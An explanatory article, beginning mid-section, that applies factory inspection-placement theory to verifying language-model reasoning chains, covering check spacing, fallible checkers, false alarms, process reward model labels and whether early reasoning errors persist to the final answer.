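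| Cost of an escape | Number of checks | Machines between checks | Machines after the last check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | about 14 | about 15 |
| 10 | 7 | 13 or 14 | 4 or 5 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 14 or 15 | 0 |

The usual gap of about 14 machines agrees with Young's formula, which gives √(2 × 100 × 1) ≈ 14.1. The factor of 2 applies even though the defects are silent, because the work done on an item before a machine spoils it is lost wherever the next check is. A well-placed check can save only the work that would have come after the defect.

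The escape cost affects little besides the length of the unchecked stretch at the end of the line. A defect introduced after the last check costs the firm 10, as much as ten operations, so that stretch should be about ten machines shorter than the other gaps. If escapes cost nothing, it can be as long as the others, and Penn and Raviv also found more symmetric plans when they set the penalty to zero. If an escape costs more than about 14, the last check should come after the last machine.

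High holding costs, by contrast, favor placing the last check earlier, because a check near the end of the line shortens few queues. Penn and Raviv conclude that a simple rule for real lines is hard to find, because the best plan depends on many figures that differ between machines.

### Does the error rate stay constant?

Evenly spaced checks are best only if an error is equally likely at every step. This is often untrue even for computers. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues report that many processors fail most often early in a run, so the intervals between checks should lengthen as the run goes on. The exact optimum is unknown for such cases, but using the average failure rate in the simple rule seems good enough in many of them.

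The same may be true of language models. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's error rate differed sharply between points in the chains, but the average rate was enough to forecast costs. They chose a checking policy in advance, forecast that it would cost 25.2 steps of generation per chain, and measured the same cost on 100 new chains.

If the error rate of each step is known, dynamic programming can find the best places to check. Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps in which the model succeeds at the first two with probability 0.7 and at the other three with probability 0.85 or 0.9. In the best plan, a user who has verified step 1 checks again after steps 2, 3 and 5. In their experiment, compared with a single check at the end, intermediate checks reduced the time for a task by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it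 by 4.5% when it came late.

Better models should need fewer checks, because their errors are further apart and the best interval between checks grows with the square root of that distance. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A PRM scored several partial solutions at regular intervals, and the model continued only the best ones. A model specialised in mathematics did best with a check every three steps. It solved about 88% of the problems with a quarter of the computing it needed to reach 87.5% with a check at every step. A weaker general model did best with a check at every step.

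On harder problems from the AIME, an American high-school competition, models tended to do better with fewer checks, although they presumably made more errors. Chen and colleagues suggest that the PRM's scores may be less reliable on those problems, or that exploring more widely helps more there. They use checks to choose among candidates instead of sending the model back, so the square-root rule doesn't strictly apply. Still, the result is a reason not to set the interval from the error rate alone. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) makes the interval depend on the verifier's accuracy as well as the problem's difficulty, which its algorithm estimates while the model is working.

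### Can the model restart from a verified prefix?

The checkpointing rules also assume that work can resume from the last verified point. With text, the developer can simply delete everything after the last verified step and let the model continue from there. The assumption fails for irreversible actions such as payments.

A restart also has to give the model a fresh chance of success. Suppose the 1% error rate comes entirely from two hard steps in every hundred, each of which the model gets wrong half the time. The model then gets through a stretch of 100 steps without error on one attempt in four, so it needs 4 attempts on average instead of the 2.7 that a constant error rate implies. If checks are cheap, the best place for them would be immediately after each hard step, so that the model repeats as little as possible.

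If the model gets a step wrong every time, restarting can't help. *Catch It Where It Happens* adds that an effective system needs more than low-effort error detection, because the model must also be able to recover from the errors. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the user marked the first wrong step before the agent redid the rest. In their model of the process, the user also explains what went wrong and gives the agent new instructions. This takes more of a person's time than a step label but can get the agent past a step it would otherwise keep getting wrong.

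## What changes when the checkers make mistakes?

The plans so far depend on checks that never make mistakes. A check that makes mistakes lets some bad items through (misses) and rejects some good ones (false alarms). In general, misses are a reason to check more, and false alarms are a reason to check less.

### Items that pass may still be bad

Suppose 19% of items are bad after stage 2 of the four-stage line, and a check there misses 20% of the bad items and rejects 5% of the good ones. It passes about 81% of all items, and 4.7% of those are bad. The manager now has to track the percentage of bad items, p, from one stage to the next.

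Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, used dynamic programming to place fallible checks. They proved that the lowest expected cost is piecewise linear and concave in p, the probability that an item is bad. Its graph is made of straight segments, each less steep than the one before. For any fixed plan, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost for a good item plus p times the cost for a bad one, which is a straight line in p. The manager picks the plan whose line is lowest at the current p, so the graph of the lowest cost is the lower edge of these lines, which has this shape.

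The best policy is usually to inspect once p passes a threshold, but Eppen and Hurst found exceptions. Each complete plan is cheapest over one unbroken range of p. Many plans begin with an inspection, however, and their ranges can be separated by one where it is cheaper not to inspect.

The escape cost also matters again once a check can miss bad items. Suppose the four-stage line has a single check after stage 4 that costs 0.3 and misses 20% of bad items. The plan costs 4.64 per item started if an escape costs 5, and 7.74 if an escape costs 50. With an error-free check, it would cost 4.30 at either escape cost. When an escape costs 50, adding a second check straight after the first lowers the plan's cost from 7.74 to 5.21. The second check helps only if it can catch what the first one missed, because a test that cannot detect some type of defect will miss it every time.

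### Good items thrown away

False alarms make the cost per item started a misleading measure. Discarding a good item saves the cost of processing it further, so a plan that wastes more good items can look cheaper. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy in Serial Production Systems* (Ballou and Pazer, 1982) used the cost per good unit that the customer accepts. The table applies that measure to the four-stage line, where each check costs 0.3 and each escape costs 5.

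| Mistakes at each check | Check after stage 4 only | Checks after stages 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.55 | **6.35** |
| 20% misses | 7.08 | **6.77** |
| 20% misses, 5% false alarms | 7.45 | **7.33** |
| 20% misses, 10% false alarms | **7.86** | 7.98 |

Misses make the extra check more valuable, because it gives the firm a second chance to catch each early defect. False alarms reduce its value, and at a false alarm rate of 10%, the check costs more than it saves.

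Ballou and Pazer distinguished "predictable" inspectors, whose error rates are known and constant, from "erratic" ones, whose error rates vary at random. Under certain conditions, the level of predictable error strongly affected how many checks to use and where to put them, but the variability hardly mattered. This makes sense if the checks err independently, because the expected cost then depends only on each check's average error rate. A developer planning human labels therefore needs to know how often annotators err on the type of problem being labeled and whether different annotators tend to make the same mistakes.

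### When should a checker reject?

Many checks produce a degree of suspicion, and someone has to decide how much suspicion is enough. Chevalier and Wein (1997), in *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly*, derived a threshold for electronic tests. If a test rejects a component, an engineer diagnoses and repairs the fault at a cost r. A false alarm costs about the same, because the engineer has to rule out every possible cause before declaring the component good. If the test accepts a bad component, the defect moves on and costs c on average. With P as the probability that the component is bad, accepting it costs P × c, so the rule is

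reject if P > r/c.

This is Deming's break-even rule applied to one suspicious item instead of a whole batch. The cost c is lower than the escape cost if a later test may still catch the defect.

If a repair costs 20 dollars and passing on a defect costs 200, the threshold is a 10% chance of a defect, so the test should reject a component that is 89% likely to be good. A sensible policy can therefore produce a high share of false alarms.

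When a developer can replace a rejected reasoning chain, r is the cost of generating another one. If generating a chain costs one cent and accepting a wrong one costs a dollar, the developer should reject any chain with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. That threshold would be far too low for training labels, because a false alarm would teach the model that a correct step is wrong.

### Circuit boards at Hewlett-Packard

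Chevalier and Wein developed their model for a Hewlett-Packard plant where inspection made up about half the manufacturing cost. The plant made about 50 types of circuit board and tested every board at three stages: an in-circuit test of each component, a functional test under simulated working conditions, and a system test of the assembled product. The managers vaguely sensed that they were testing too much. Under the model's plans for three representative types of board, the plant would drop at least one test.

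| Board type | Tests to keep | Calculated cut in inspection cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In-circuit and system | 20% |
| 2 | Functional only | 23% |
| 3 | Functional and system | 6.5% |

The paper's conclusion gives a more cautious figure for these savings, 10% to 20%. The savings depend on a guess, because the plant had always run all three tests and its records didn't show what the functional test would find on boards that had skipped the in-circuit test. Chevalier and Wein assumed that the number of false alarms would stay the same and that misses would rise in proportion to the number of incoming defects.

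They also couldn't estimate the measurement noise well enough to use their own threshold. The plant took nearly 24,000 readings of 79 components for them, but their variance estimates could still be off by about 50% in either direction. Overestimating the noise by 11% was enough to put a cutoff where a component was only 20% to 40% likely to be good, instead of the intended 90%. They settled for rejecting a component once it was more likely bad than good, which they calculated would cut the cost of the in-circuit component test by roughly 5% on one type of board.

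In the readings for all four inductors, the noise varied more than the components did, so the test couldn't separate good ones from bad. The plant's engineers had already noticed that about 55% of the components that failed the in-circuit test were good.

The plant used parts of the model for about two years and dropped the in-circuit test for some new boards, although its managers had been leaning towards using that test more. The engineers believed they had saved a lot of money, but they couldn't isolate the model's effect on costs or on failures in the field. A developer who has always labelled every step would have the same gap in their records, with no data on what a final reading would catch without the earlier labels.

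### How false alarms add up along a chain

Someone who checks a whole chain makes a judgement about every step. If each right step draws a false alarm with probability α, independently of the others, a correct chain of n steps gets at least one with probability

1 − (1 − α)^n.

If a checker wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, and its errors are independent, a correct 30-step chain has about a 45% chance of being flagged at least once. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a false-alarm rate below 0.17% per step.

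A false-alarm rate of 2% per step is realistic. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on human step labels. It rejected about 14% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions in *ProcessBench*, which average 7.4 steps, so its false-alarm rate was about 2% per step. Language models used as judges can have much higher rates. In *C2-Faith* (2026), GPT-4.1 caught 82.7% of the planted bad steps but also flagged 11.4% of the original, correct ones. At that rate, 97% of correct 30-step chains would get at least one false alarm. The share is lower if false alarms cluster, for example because an annotator misreads a definition and flags every step that uses it.

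False alarms can outnumber real errors. Suppose a model gets 1% of its steps wrong, and the check catches every error but also wrongly flags 2% of correct steps. About 74% of 30-step chains are correct, but the check rejects 60% of all chains, and more than half of those it rejects are correct. False alarms can also put the first-error label on the wrong step. If the first real error is at step 20, there is a 32% chance of a false alarm before it.

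The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. A developer who discards every finished chain with an alarm needs 83% more chains to get the same number of correct ones. If the model instead rewrites only the flagged step, it generates about 2% more steps.

In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy between those two, in which the model attempts the whole problem again. A panel of language models looked for defects in 1,920 solutions to AIME competition problems, and the model that had written the solutions retried the 877 flagged ones. When it was told only which steps were suspect, it corrected 146 of 372 wrong answers and spoiled 27 of 505 right ones. At those rates, and ignoring the extra compute, a retry is worthwhile if the first answer has more than about a 12% chance of being wrong. When the model also received a description of each defect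 and its severity, it corrected 181 answers and spoiled 18, which lowers the threshold to about 7%.

A second opinion on each flagged step removes most false alarms. If two independent checkers each wrongly flag 2% of correct steps, both flag the same correct step only 0.04% of the time, so 1.2% of correct 30-step chains contain a step that both wrongly flag. But if each checker catches 80% of errors, both catch only 64%. Wang and colleagues saw this trade-off when they took a majority vote among model judges. Between 86% and 93% of the steps that the majority flagged were wrong, but the majority caught only 38% to 63% of the wrong steps. Counting a step as wrong if any judge flagged it worked much better overall.

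### How often are real labels wrong?

It is hard to measure how often a single annotator errs without knowing the right labels, but the agreement figures from *ProcessBench* (Zheng et al.) allow a rough estimate. *ProcessBench* started with three annotators per solution and added up to two more until three gave the same label. If annotators err independently and no two make the same mistake, one annotator's error rate can be estimated from the share of solutions on which the first three agreed. That rate is about 24% for flawed solutions and 7% for flawless ones on Omni-MATH, and about 13% and 1% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K.

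These estimates are probably too low, since the annotators had reference solutions and the team discarded the most disputed cases. Even so, o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, working without reference solutions, came within about two percentage points of them on all four parts of *ProcessBench*. On fairly short solutions, then, a model was already about as reliable as one expert, though less reliable than three experts who agreed.

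The next table compares the error rates of several checkers on Omni-MATH. A checker misjudges a flawed solution if it accepts the solution or names the wrong step as the first error.

| Checker | Flawed solutions misjudged | Flawless solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator (estimate) | 24% | 7% |
| o1-mini as judge | 25% | 8% |
| PRM trained on human labels | 70% | 14% |
| PRM trained on a model judge's labels | 78% | 5% |
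| PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels | 88% | 46% |
| Answer key | 34% accepted | Very few |

The three PRMs come from Zhang and colleagues. A PRM makes mistakes beyond those in its labels, so these rates are much higher than the labels' error rates. The judge and the Monte Carlo method labelled the same 860,000 solutions, so that comparison is fair. The human labels covered about 264,000 samples from a different collection, whose problems all came from MATH, a set of competition problems. Despite having less data, the PRM trained on the human labels did best on the three harder parts of *ProcessBench*. The Monte Carlo PRM did best on GSM8K.

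The 34% that the answer key accepts are flawed solutions with right answers. The share is this high partly because Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The key almost never rejects sound solutions. Fewer than 1% of all cases were solutions that the key marked wrong but in which the annotators found no error.

Long proofs are harder to label. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), human experts labelled 1,860 steps that leading models had written for recent olympiad problems. The work, including three rounds of review, took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. At that pace, labelling the 75,000 solutions that Lightman and colleagues collected would have taken more than 90 years of full-time work.

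Pandit and colleagues then compared 29 automatic checkers with these labels. They scored each checker by balanced F1, the harmonic mean of its accuracies on right and wrong steps. Tossing a coin scores 50. GPT-5 scored 85.8 on single steps and 69.7 at finding the first error. The weaker language models mostly failed by accepting nearly every step. One accepted a step that claimed a general result but proved it for a single input. At finding first errors, Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on *ProcessBench* but 2.5 on these labels.

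In 2026, Wang and colleagues gave the same steps to newer models. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, and 85.3 with the original instructions, so it did no better than GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. It missed 37.5% of the wrong steps and, judging from its other scores, flagged about 10% of the correct ones. Three copies of a cheaper open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 82.3 after discussing their findings. They cost about 6 cents per solution, compared with 40 cents for Opus 4.6. A human label took more than two hours of expert time. The three copies scored only 61.5 on DeltaBench, which contains longer reasoning.

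False alarms are especially common in long, unedited reasoning. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, had people label 1,171 sentences from 13 such chains. GPT-5 found about 66% of the errors, but only 43% of its flags were correct. With different instructions, it found 4% of the errors. The researchers' own system found 80%, and 31% of its flags were correct. They preferred this balance because a user can dismiss a false alarm more easily than search a long chain for a missed error. The sample is small, but Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, also found that the accuracy of every model they tested depended on the prompt. Smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than the leading ones but up to about 25% less consistent.

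Part of a judge's error rate depends on how strict it is. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), three models examined the same 300 solutions for illegitimate shortcuts. GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4% of them, while Claude and Gemini each flagged about 26%. Developers can adjust strictness to suit the costs, as Chevalier and Wein did with their cutoffs, but this cannot fix a check that tests for the wrong thing. A step checker in the same paper passed 14.7% of the solutions that reached the right answer by a shortcut, and flagged 53.0% of the correct solutions without shortcuts for local slips. A solution that finds a number by trial and error may contain no wrong step and still skip the analysis the problem was meant to test.

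### Why Monte Carlo labels are too generous

Monte Carlo labels take no human time, but they often differ from human ones. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a set of human-labelled steps. Labels from seven models agreed with the human labels only 61% to 67% of the time. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

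The main cause of undeserved passes is self-correction. In the pen problem, one of eight rollouts redid the wrong subtraction and reached the right profit. Under the usual rule, a step counts as right if any rollout from it reaches the right answer, so the wrong subtraction is labeled right even though the rollout succeeded by correcting it.

Running more rollouts makes this worse. If the model recovers from a wrong step one time in eight, the chance of at least one recovery is 66% with eight rollouts and 99% with 32. A model that is better at noticing its mistakes recovers more often, so even more of its wrong steps are labeled correct.

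The opposite mistake also occurs, mainly on hard problems. If a step is right but the model finishes the problem correctly from there only 10% of the time, all eight rollouts fail 43% of the time, and the step is labeled wrong. This may explain why the Monte Carlo PRM in the table rejected so many flawless olympiad solutions. A stricter rule would mislabel even more right steps, and when Zhang and colleagues required more of the eight rollouts to succeed, the resulting PRMs got worse.

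To address self-correction, Xie and colleagues had a language model read each successful rollout and stop counting it as a success if it had explicitly corrected the step in question. Agreement with the human labels rose to between 67% and 71%. On *ProcessBench*, the average F1 score, calculated in the same way as balanced F1, rose from 30.4 for a PRM trained on the raw labels to 44.3 for one trained on the filtered labels. It reached 57.4 after further rounds in which the PRM revised labels that strongly conflicted with its predictions. One solution treated 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on raw labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100, and the one trained on filtered labels gave it 42.6.

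Another remedy is to combine two labels that go wrong for different reasons. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo method and a model judge placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the solutions passed this filter, and a PRM trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. A PRM trained on 1.5 million filtered samples scored 73.5 on *ProcessBench*, compared with 56.5 for the PRM of the same size trained on human labels. The filtered set had nearly six times as many samples but required no new human labels.

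Agreement between automatic labels doesn't guarantee that a PRM will be accurate on harder problems. A larger PRM trained in the same way scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench* but 37.3, worse than a coin toss, at finding first errors in the olympiad proofs of *Hard2Verify*.

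## Does a wrong step stay detectable to the end of a chain?

A check at the end of a chain, however accurate, can catch an early mistake only if the mistake is still in the work and the checker can still see it. Many models of factory inspection assume both conditions hold. Either can fail in a reasoning chain, because reasoning models sometimes repair their own errors and sometimes reach the right answer without repairing them.

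### One observation, two unknowns

A defect can remain in the work even when the check used can no longer detect it, as in Trippi's sealed assemblies. In text, a wrong sentence usually stays on the page even after a later step corrects it, because a model rarely deletes what it has written. Here, an error counts as removed if a later step replaces the wrong result and the answer no longer depends on that result.

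Let d be the probability that an error still affects the work at the end, and s the probability that the final check detects such an error. The final check then catches a share d × s of all errors and misses a share d × (1 − s). The model itself repairs the remaining 1 − d.

Outcome labels measure only the product d × s. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examines 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for testing AI models, and identifies the first false step, if any, in each solution. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the solutions. Of the 107 solutions with a false step, 83 ended in a wrong answer, so checking final answers would catch about 78% of the flawed solutions. If the models had repaired the errors in the other 22%, d would be 0.78 and nothing would escape. If they had repaired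 none, s would be 0.78 and 22% of the flawed solutions would escape. The outcome labels are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires reading the chains.

### What the factory models assume

Penn and Raviv's model requires defects to stay detectable as they move down the line. Chevalier and Wein allow their tests to miss defects, but they assume that a defect detectable at one stage is also detectable at every later stage. Their model also includes defects that become detectable only at a later stage and defects that never do. These assumptions suit circuit boards, where the tests progress from single components to the whole working product, although the later tests make it harder to find the source of a fault.

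Specialised stations lack this ability and can detect only the defects of specific operations. Mirchandani, Agnetis and Rebello (1995) developed several models for placing them, which can also be used to decide whether each station repairs or scraps what it rejects. Placing such stations can be much harder than in the basic model. Penn and Raviv report that Rebello and colleagues studied how to maximise the share of good items on a fixed budget when each station can check only the operation just before it. That problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

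In the four-stage line from the earlier sections, the total cost depends heavily on whether defects stay detectable after later stages. Each check costs 0.3 and each escaped defect costs 5. A single check after stage 4 gives a total cost of 4.30 if it can detect every defect. If it can detect only defects from stage 4, the total is 5.52, barely below the 5.72 with no checks. In that case, the best plan is to check after every stage, which brings the total to 4.47.

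A check on a reasoning chain can resemble either kind of station. Someone who reads the whole chain can in principle find any earlier error. A checker who compares each step only with the previous one is more like a specialised station, and would accept later steps that correctly build on a wrong subtraction. Comparing the final answer with an answer key can reveal an error from any step, but only if the error changes the answer.

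### Five things that can follow a wrong step

Suppose a model has just written 72 − 8 = 66 in the pen problem, where the true profit is 78 dollars.

| What happens next | Example | Is the error still in the work? | Does an answer key catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open correction | "Wait, 72 − 8 is 64." The profit is 78. | No | No |
| Silent correction | "64 pens bring in 128 dollars." The profit is 78. | No | No |
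| Right answer by luck | "66 pens bring in 128 dollars." The profit is 78. | Yes | **No** |
| Plausible work on top of the error | "66 pens bring in 132 dollars." The profit is 82. | Yes | Yes |
| Further errors because of it | "66 pens from 6 boxes makes 11 per box, so the boxes held 11 pens." | Yes | Usually |

Only the lucky answer is clearly an escape. With both kinds of correction, the wrong sentence stays in the text, but the result no longer depends on it.

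In real chains, a model can correct a wrong step without saying so. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-4o. Asked for the number of bananas in a basket, the model wrote y = 2 × y, which is true only if y is 0. Two steps later it used 2 × 70 = 140 without comment and reached the right answer.

In another of their examples, DeepSeek V3 subtracted two prices in the wrong order and found that a banana cost minus 60 dollars. It then assumed that the problem statement contained a mistake and dropped the minus sign. The first error had led to a second that happened to cancel it, so the final answer was right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also lucky on a problem from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. It tried one set of numbers for n = 2, found that they failed, and correctly concluded that no n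 above 1 could work, although one failed attempt doesn't prove this.

In *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, Bao and Carpuat (2026) show Qwen3-8B carrying an error through to its finished translation. Translating a phrase about a chick's down into Spanish, the model chose "plumilla", a pen nib, instead of "plumón". In another of their examples, a chain first translates "bank" as "el banco", switches to "la orilla" because the text mentions a river, and then goes back to "el banco", so even an explicit correction may not last.

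### Do models repair their own errors?

Models trained to reason at length often correct themselves explicitly. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used language models to divide 1,260 chains into about 248,000 short steps and map which steps built on which. The chains came from three reasoning models and two ordinary ones, working on mathematics, science and debating questions. There were about 19 checks on a recent step per chain and about 6 on a final answer. When a model explicitly corrected a step, the new version was more likely to be right than the original and more likely to contribute to a correct final answer.

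They also found that the reasoning models didn't use most of their wrong steps to derive the final answer. This is the clearest evidence against defects persisting in long chains. The unused steps include abandoned attempts as well as corrected errors, so the finding doesn't mean that the models noticed most of their errors.

The finding also depends on the automatic map of links between steps, which scored an F1 of only 0.65 against the human links on the chains that people had annotated. The links are based on the text, and Lee and colleagues found that they didn't match measurements of how much one step causally influenced another. A step that nothing later in the text refers to may still have affected what the model wrote.

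Silent corrections seem to be much rarer. Arcuschin and colleagues searched for them in the answers that five models without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave to about 23,000 problems. They used another language model to examine the answers in four passes. The share of correct answers with a silent correction was at most 0.12% on GSM8K, 0.44% to 2.07% on the harder MATH problems, and 0.22% to 2.14% on mathematics and physics questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU.

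The researchers treat this as a negative result because they suspect that even these few cases came from memorised answers, though they describe their evidence of memorisation as minimal. A model that has seen a problem before can return to the known answer regardless of its earlier steps, but it could not do that on a new problem.

*ProcessBench* found a wrong step in 3.5% of GSM8K solutions with right answers, about 30 times the highest rate of silent correction that Arcuschin and colleagues found on that dataset. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, but it suggests that silent correction explains few of the right answers that contain wrong steps. Silent correction may be more common in reasoning models, which Arcuschin and colleagues did not include in this search.

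### Does a bad start lead to a wrong answer?

Several studies conclude that early errors do lasting damage. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 chains for each of 60 problems from the AIME competition, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B. They treated the word "Alternatively" as the start of a new step. They cut each chain after the first step, made the model answer immediately, and counted the step as incorrect if that answer was wrong. On average, the accuracy of the completed chains dropped by 40% when the first step was incorrect, and the correlation between the immediate and final answers was 0.60.

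A hard problem could cause both the bad start and the wrong answer. Liao and colleagues partly controlled for this by excluding problems that a model always or never solved and dividing the rest into three difficulty levels. The drop was 43% on the hardest group and 33% on the easiest. So difficulty doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, although each group still covers a wide range of difficulty.

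A more basic weakness is that a wrong answer after the first step doesn't prove that the step contains an error. The model may have started well and needed more time. The study shows that an early answer predicts the final one, but not that early errors persist.

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split chains from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, into paragraphs. Gemini 3 Pro marked the invalid paragraphs, and people checked its work. More than 85% of failures began in the first 30% of the chain. The model then typically wrote many more paragraphs that were each plausible but relied on the error, a pattern the paper calls an "epistemic spiral". In 43.5% of the chains, only one paragraph was invalid.

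These results can't show how often errors persist, because a paragraph counted as invalid only if it introduced an error that prevented the model from reaching the correct final answer. An error that the model later repaired would not count.

The failures may also appear early partly because errors make chains longer. Suppose a chain would normally run to 40 paragraphs and goes wrong at the 20th, which is halfway through. If the error causes the model to continue to 100 paragraphs, the same error is only 20% of the way through. Zhu and colleagues found that failed chains were much longer than successful ones, mostly because of what came after the error.

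Their recovery test is more informative about difficulty. They returned to the last valid paragraph before each error and sampled several new continuations. In just over 20% of failed chains, at least one continuation reached the right answer. In the others, none of the sampled continuations did, so the wrong step may have been a symptom of a problem that the model could not solve. The test doesn't measure whether the model can repair an error, because every continuation began before the error.

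Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, made a comparison that controls for difficulty better. They kept the first 75% of each chain, discarded the rest and had the model write a new ending. They averaged the results over problems for which the model had produced both right and wrong answers. Across five models and four sets of mathematics and science problems, the original answer returned in

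- 45.0% to 95.5% of cases if it was right
- 14.0% to 61.7% of cases if it was wrong.

Right answers returned more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and problem set. Right answers returned much more often on easier problems, but difficulty had only a weak effect on how often wrong answers returned.

In most combinations, wrong answers recurred less than half the time. They should have recurred nearly every time if errors in the first three quarters of a chain usually determined the outcome. This result is hard to reconcile with the early, lasting failures that Zhu and colleagues describe, but Zhu's team used a far smaller model than the ones Iwase and colleagues used, which ranged from 9 to 120 billion parameters.

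The return rate is still not a reliable measure of defect persistence. When a wrong answer changes, the new one may also be wrong. The original error may have been in the last quarter, which the researchers removed. A common wrong answer may also return because the problem makes that mistake likely, even if the retained text contains no error. To separate these cases, a researcher would have to locate the error and then count how many continuations from just after it reach the right answer.

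### What happens when researchers plant an error?

Planting an error in a chain controls for problem difficulty, because the same model can attempt the same problem with and without the error. Liao and colleagues took correct final solutions, deleted the sentences that gave away the answer, and used the rest to start a new chain. In the wrong version, they changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10. They then added "Alternatively" to both versions and let the model continue.

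| Planted error | Models | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly complete solution with a wrong result, at the start | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% with the correct version, 28.5% with the wrong one |
| The same | Qwen3-8B | 71.4% with the correct version, 37.0% with the wrong one |
| Flawed first step, in the LaBoR benchmark | Eight reasoning models | Drop of up to 11.4% |
| Wrong number at step 2 of a grade-school solution | Tested in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* | Drop of about 15% |
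| Wrong number at step 4, the last | The same | Drop of about 52% |

The large drops in the first two results need careful reading because the planted text was nearly a full solution with a wrong number at the end. That is closer to a late error moved to the front than to an ordinary slip in step 1. The correct version also gave the model most of a solution, so part of the gap comes from losing that help. The drop was far smaller on LaBoR, a benchmark by Liao and colleagues of problems with flawed first steps. The kind of error seems to matter at least as much as its position.

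Experiments conflict on whether early or late errors do more harm. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* found late errors more damaging. It took correct chains, changed a number slightly or swapped an operation for its opposite, such as plus for minus, and had the model continue from there. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disturbed the reasoning of open models in seven ways at fixed points. Iwase and colleagues report that this second study found early disturbances more harmful.

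The length of the chains may explain the difference. A wrong number in the last step of a four-step solution is practically a wrong answer, because the model has no room left to correct it. A reasoning model often finds the answer long before it stops writing, so a disturbance near the end may come after the model has settled the answer. Iwase and colleagues cite earlier work in which such models had the right answer in their first attempt in over 92% of cases, yet spent about 40% of their text on later attempts. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly.

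A planted error can also corrupt the written reasoning without making the final answer wrong. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this often happened in reasoning models. Checking only the final answer would miss the error, but a person reading the chain would find it. Whether such a chain counts as repaired depends on whether the developer wants only a correct answer or also a sound written argument for it.

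Planted errors may be easier or harder to recover from than natural ones. A model may readily detect a mistake it would never have made, whereas its own mistakes often come from gaps in its knowledge. However, Von Recum and colleagues found that a change of style could impair recovery even without a factual error, so the insertion itself can make recovery harder.

Persistence can also be tested by removing errors that the model made naturally. Bao and Carpuat had bilingual specialists examine errors in the reasoning behind 60 translations by Qwen3-8B. Among the errors the specialists confirmed, 84.0% of those in the Spanish chains and 41.1% of those in the Urdu chains also appeared in the translation. Even the high Spanish rate is not clear evidence of persistence, because when Bao and Carpuat removed errors from the reasoning and had the model translate again, the translations often kept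 the same faults.

The simplest explanation is that the reasoning error and the translation error had a common cause, such as a word the model didn't know. Those percentages also overestimate how often errors persist, because Bao and Carpuat had already excluded every error that the chain later fixed. The Spanish figure is based on only about 30 confirmed errors.

### How often do wrong steps lead to right answers?

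Estimates of how many right answers rest on faulty reasoning vary widely, partly because researchers count different things.

| Study | Problems | Right answers with faulty reasoning | What counts as faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | GSM8K | 3.5% | Any wrong step |
| Zheng and colleagues | Omni-MATH | 51.8% | Any wrong step |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Very hard physics | 15.6% (24 of 154) | Any false claim |
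| Arcuschin and colleagues | Putnam competition | 1.2% to 18.8%, by model | An illogical step that the answer relies on |

In the *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) benchmark, annotators award up to 7 points for covering the steps of a standard solution. Of 996 right answers, 66 (6.6%) scored 3 or less. This only approximates the rate of faulty reasoning, because a valid but unusual method could score badly and a solution with one serious error could still score well.

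The Putnam figures are the strictest, because Arcuschin and colleagues excluded steps the model later took back and reviewed every flagged solution by hand. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking had the highest. For all three developers, the reasoning model had a lower rate than the ordinary one. With a newer model as the automatic judge, the rates rose to between 9.9% and 43.1%, so they depend heavily on how strict the judge is.

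In the physics solutions, a false claim counted as an error even if the model made it while exploring an approach that it later dropped. Some of the 24 chains may therefore contain harmless errors instead of lucky ones. These chains were also the hardest to label, and the lead author had to settle 16 of them. Labelling the solutions independently, the physicists and the language models agreed on whether there was an error in 79.3% of cases, but when both named a step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time.

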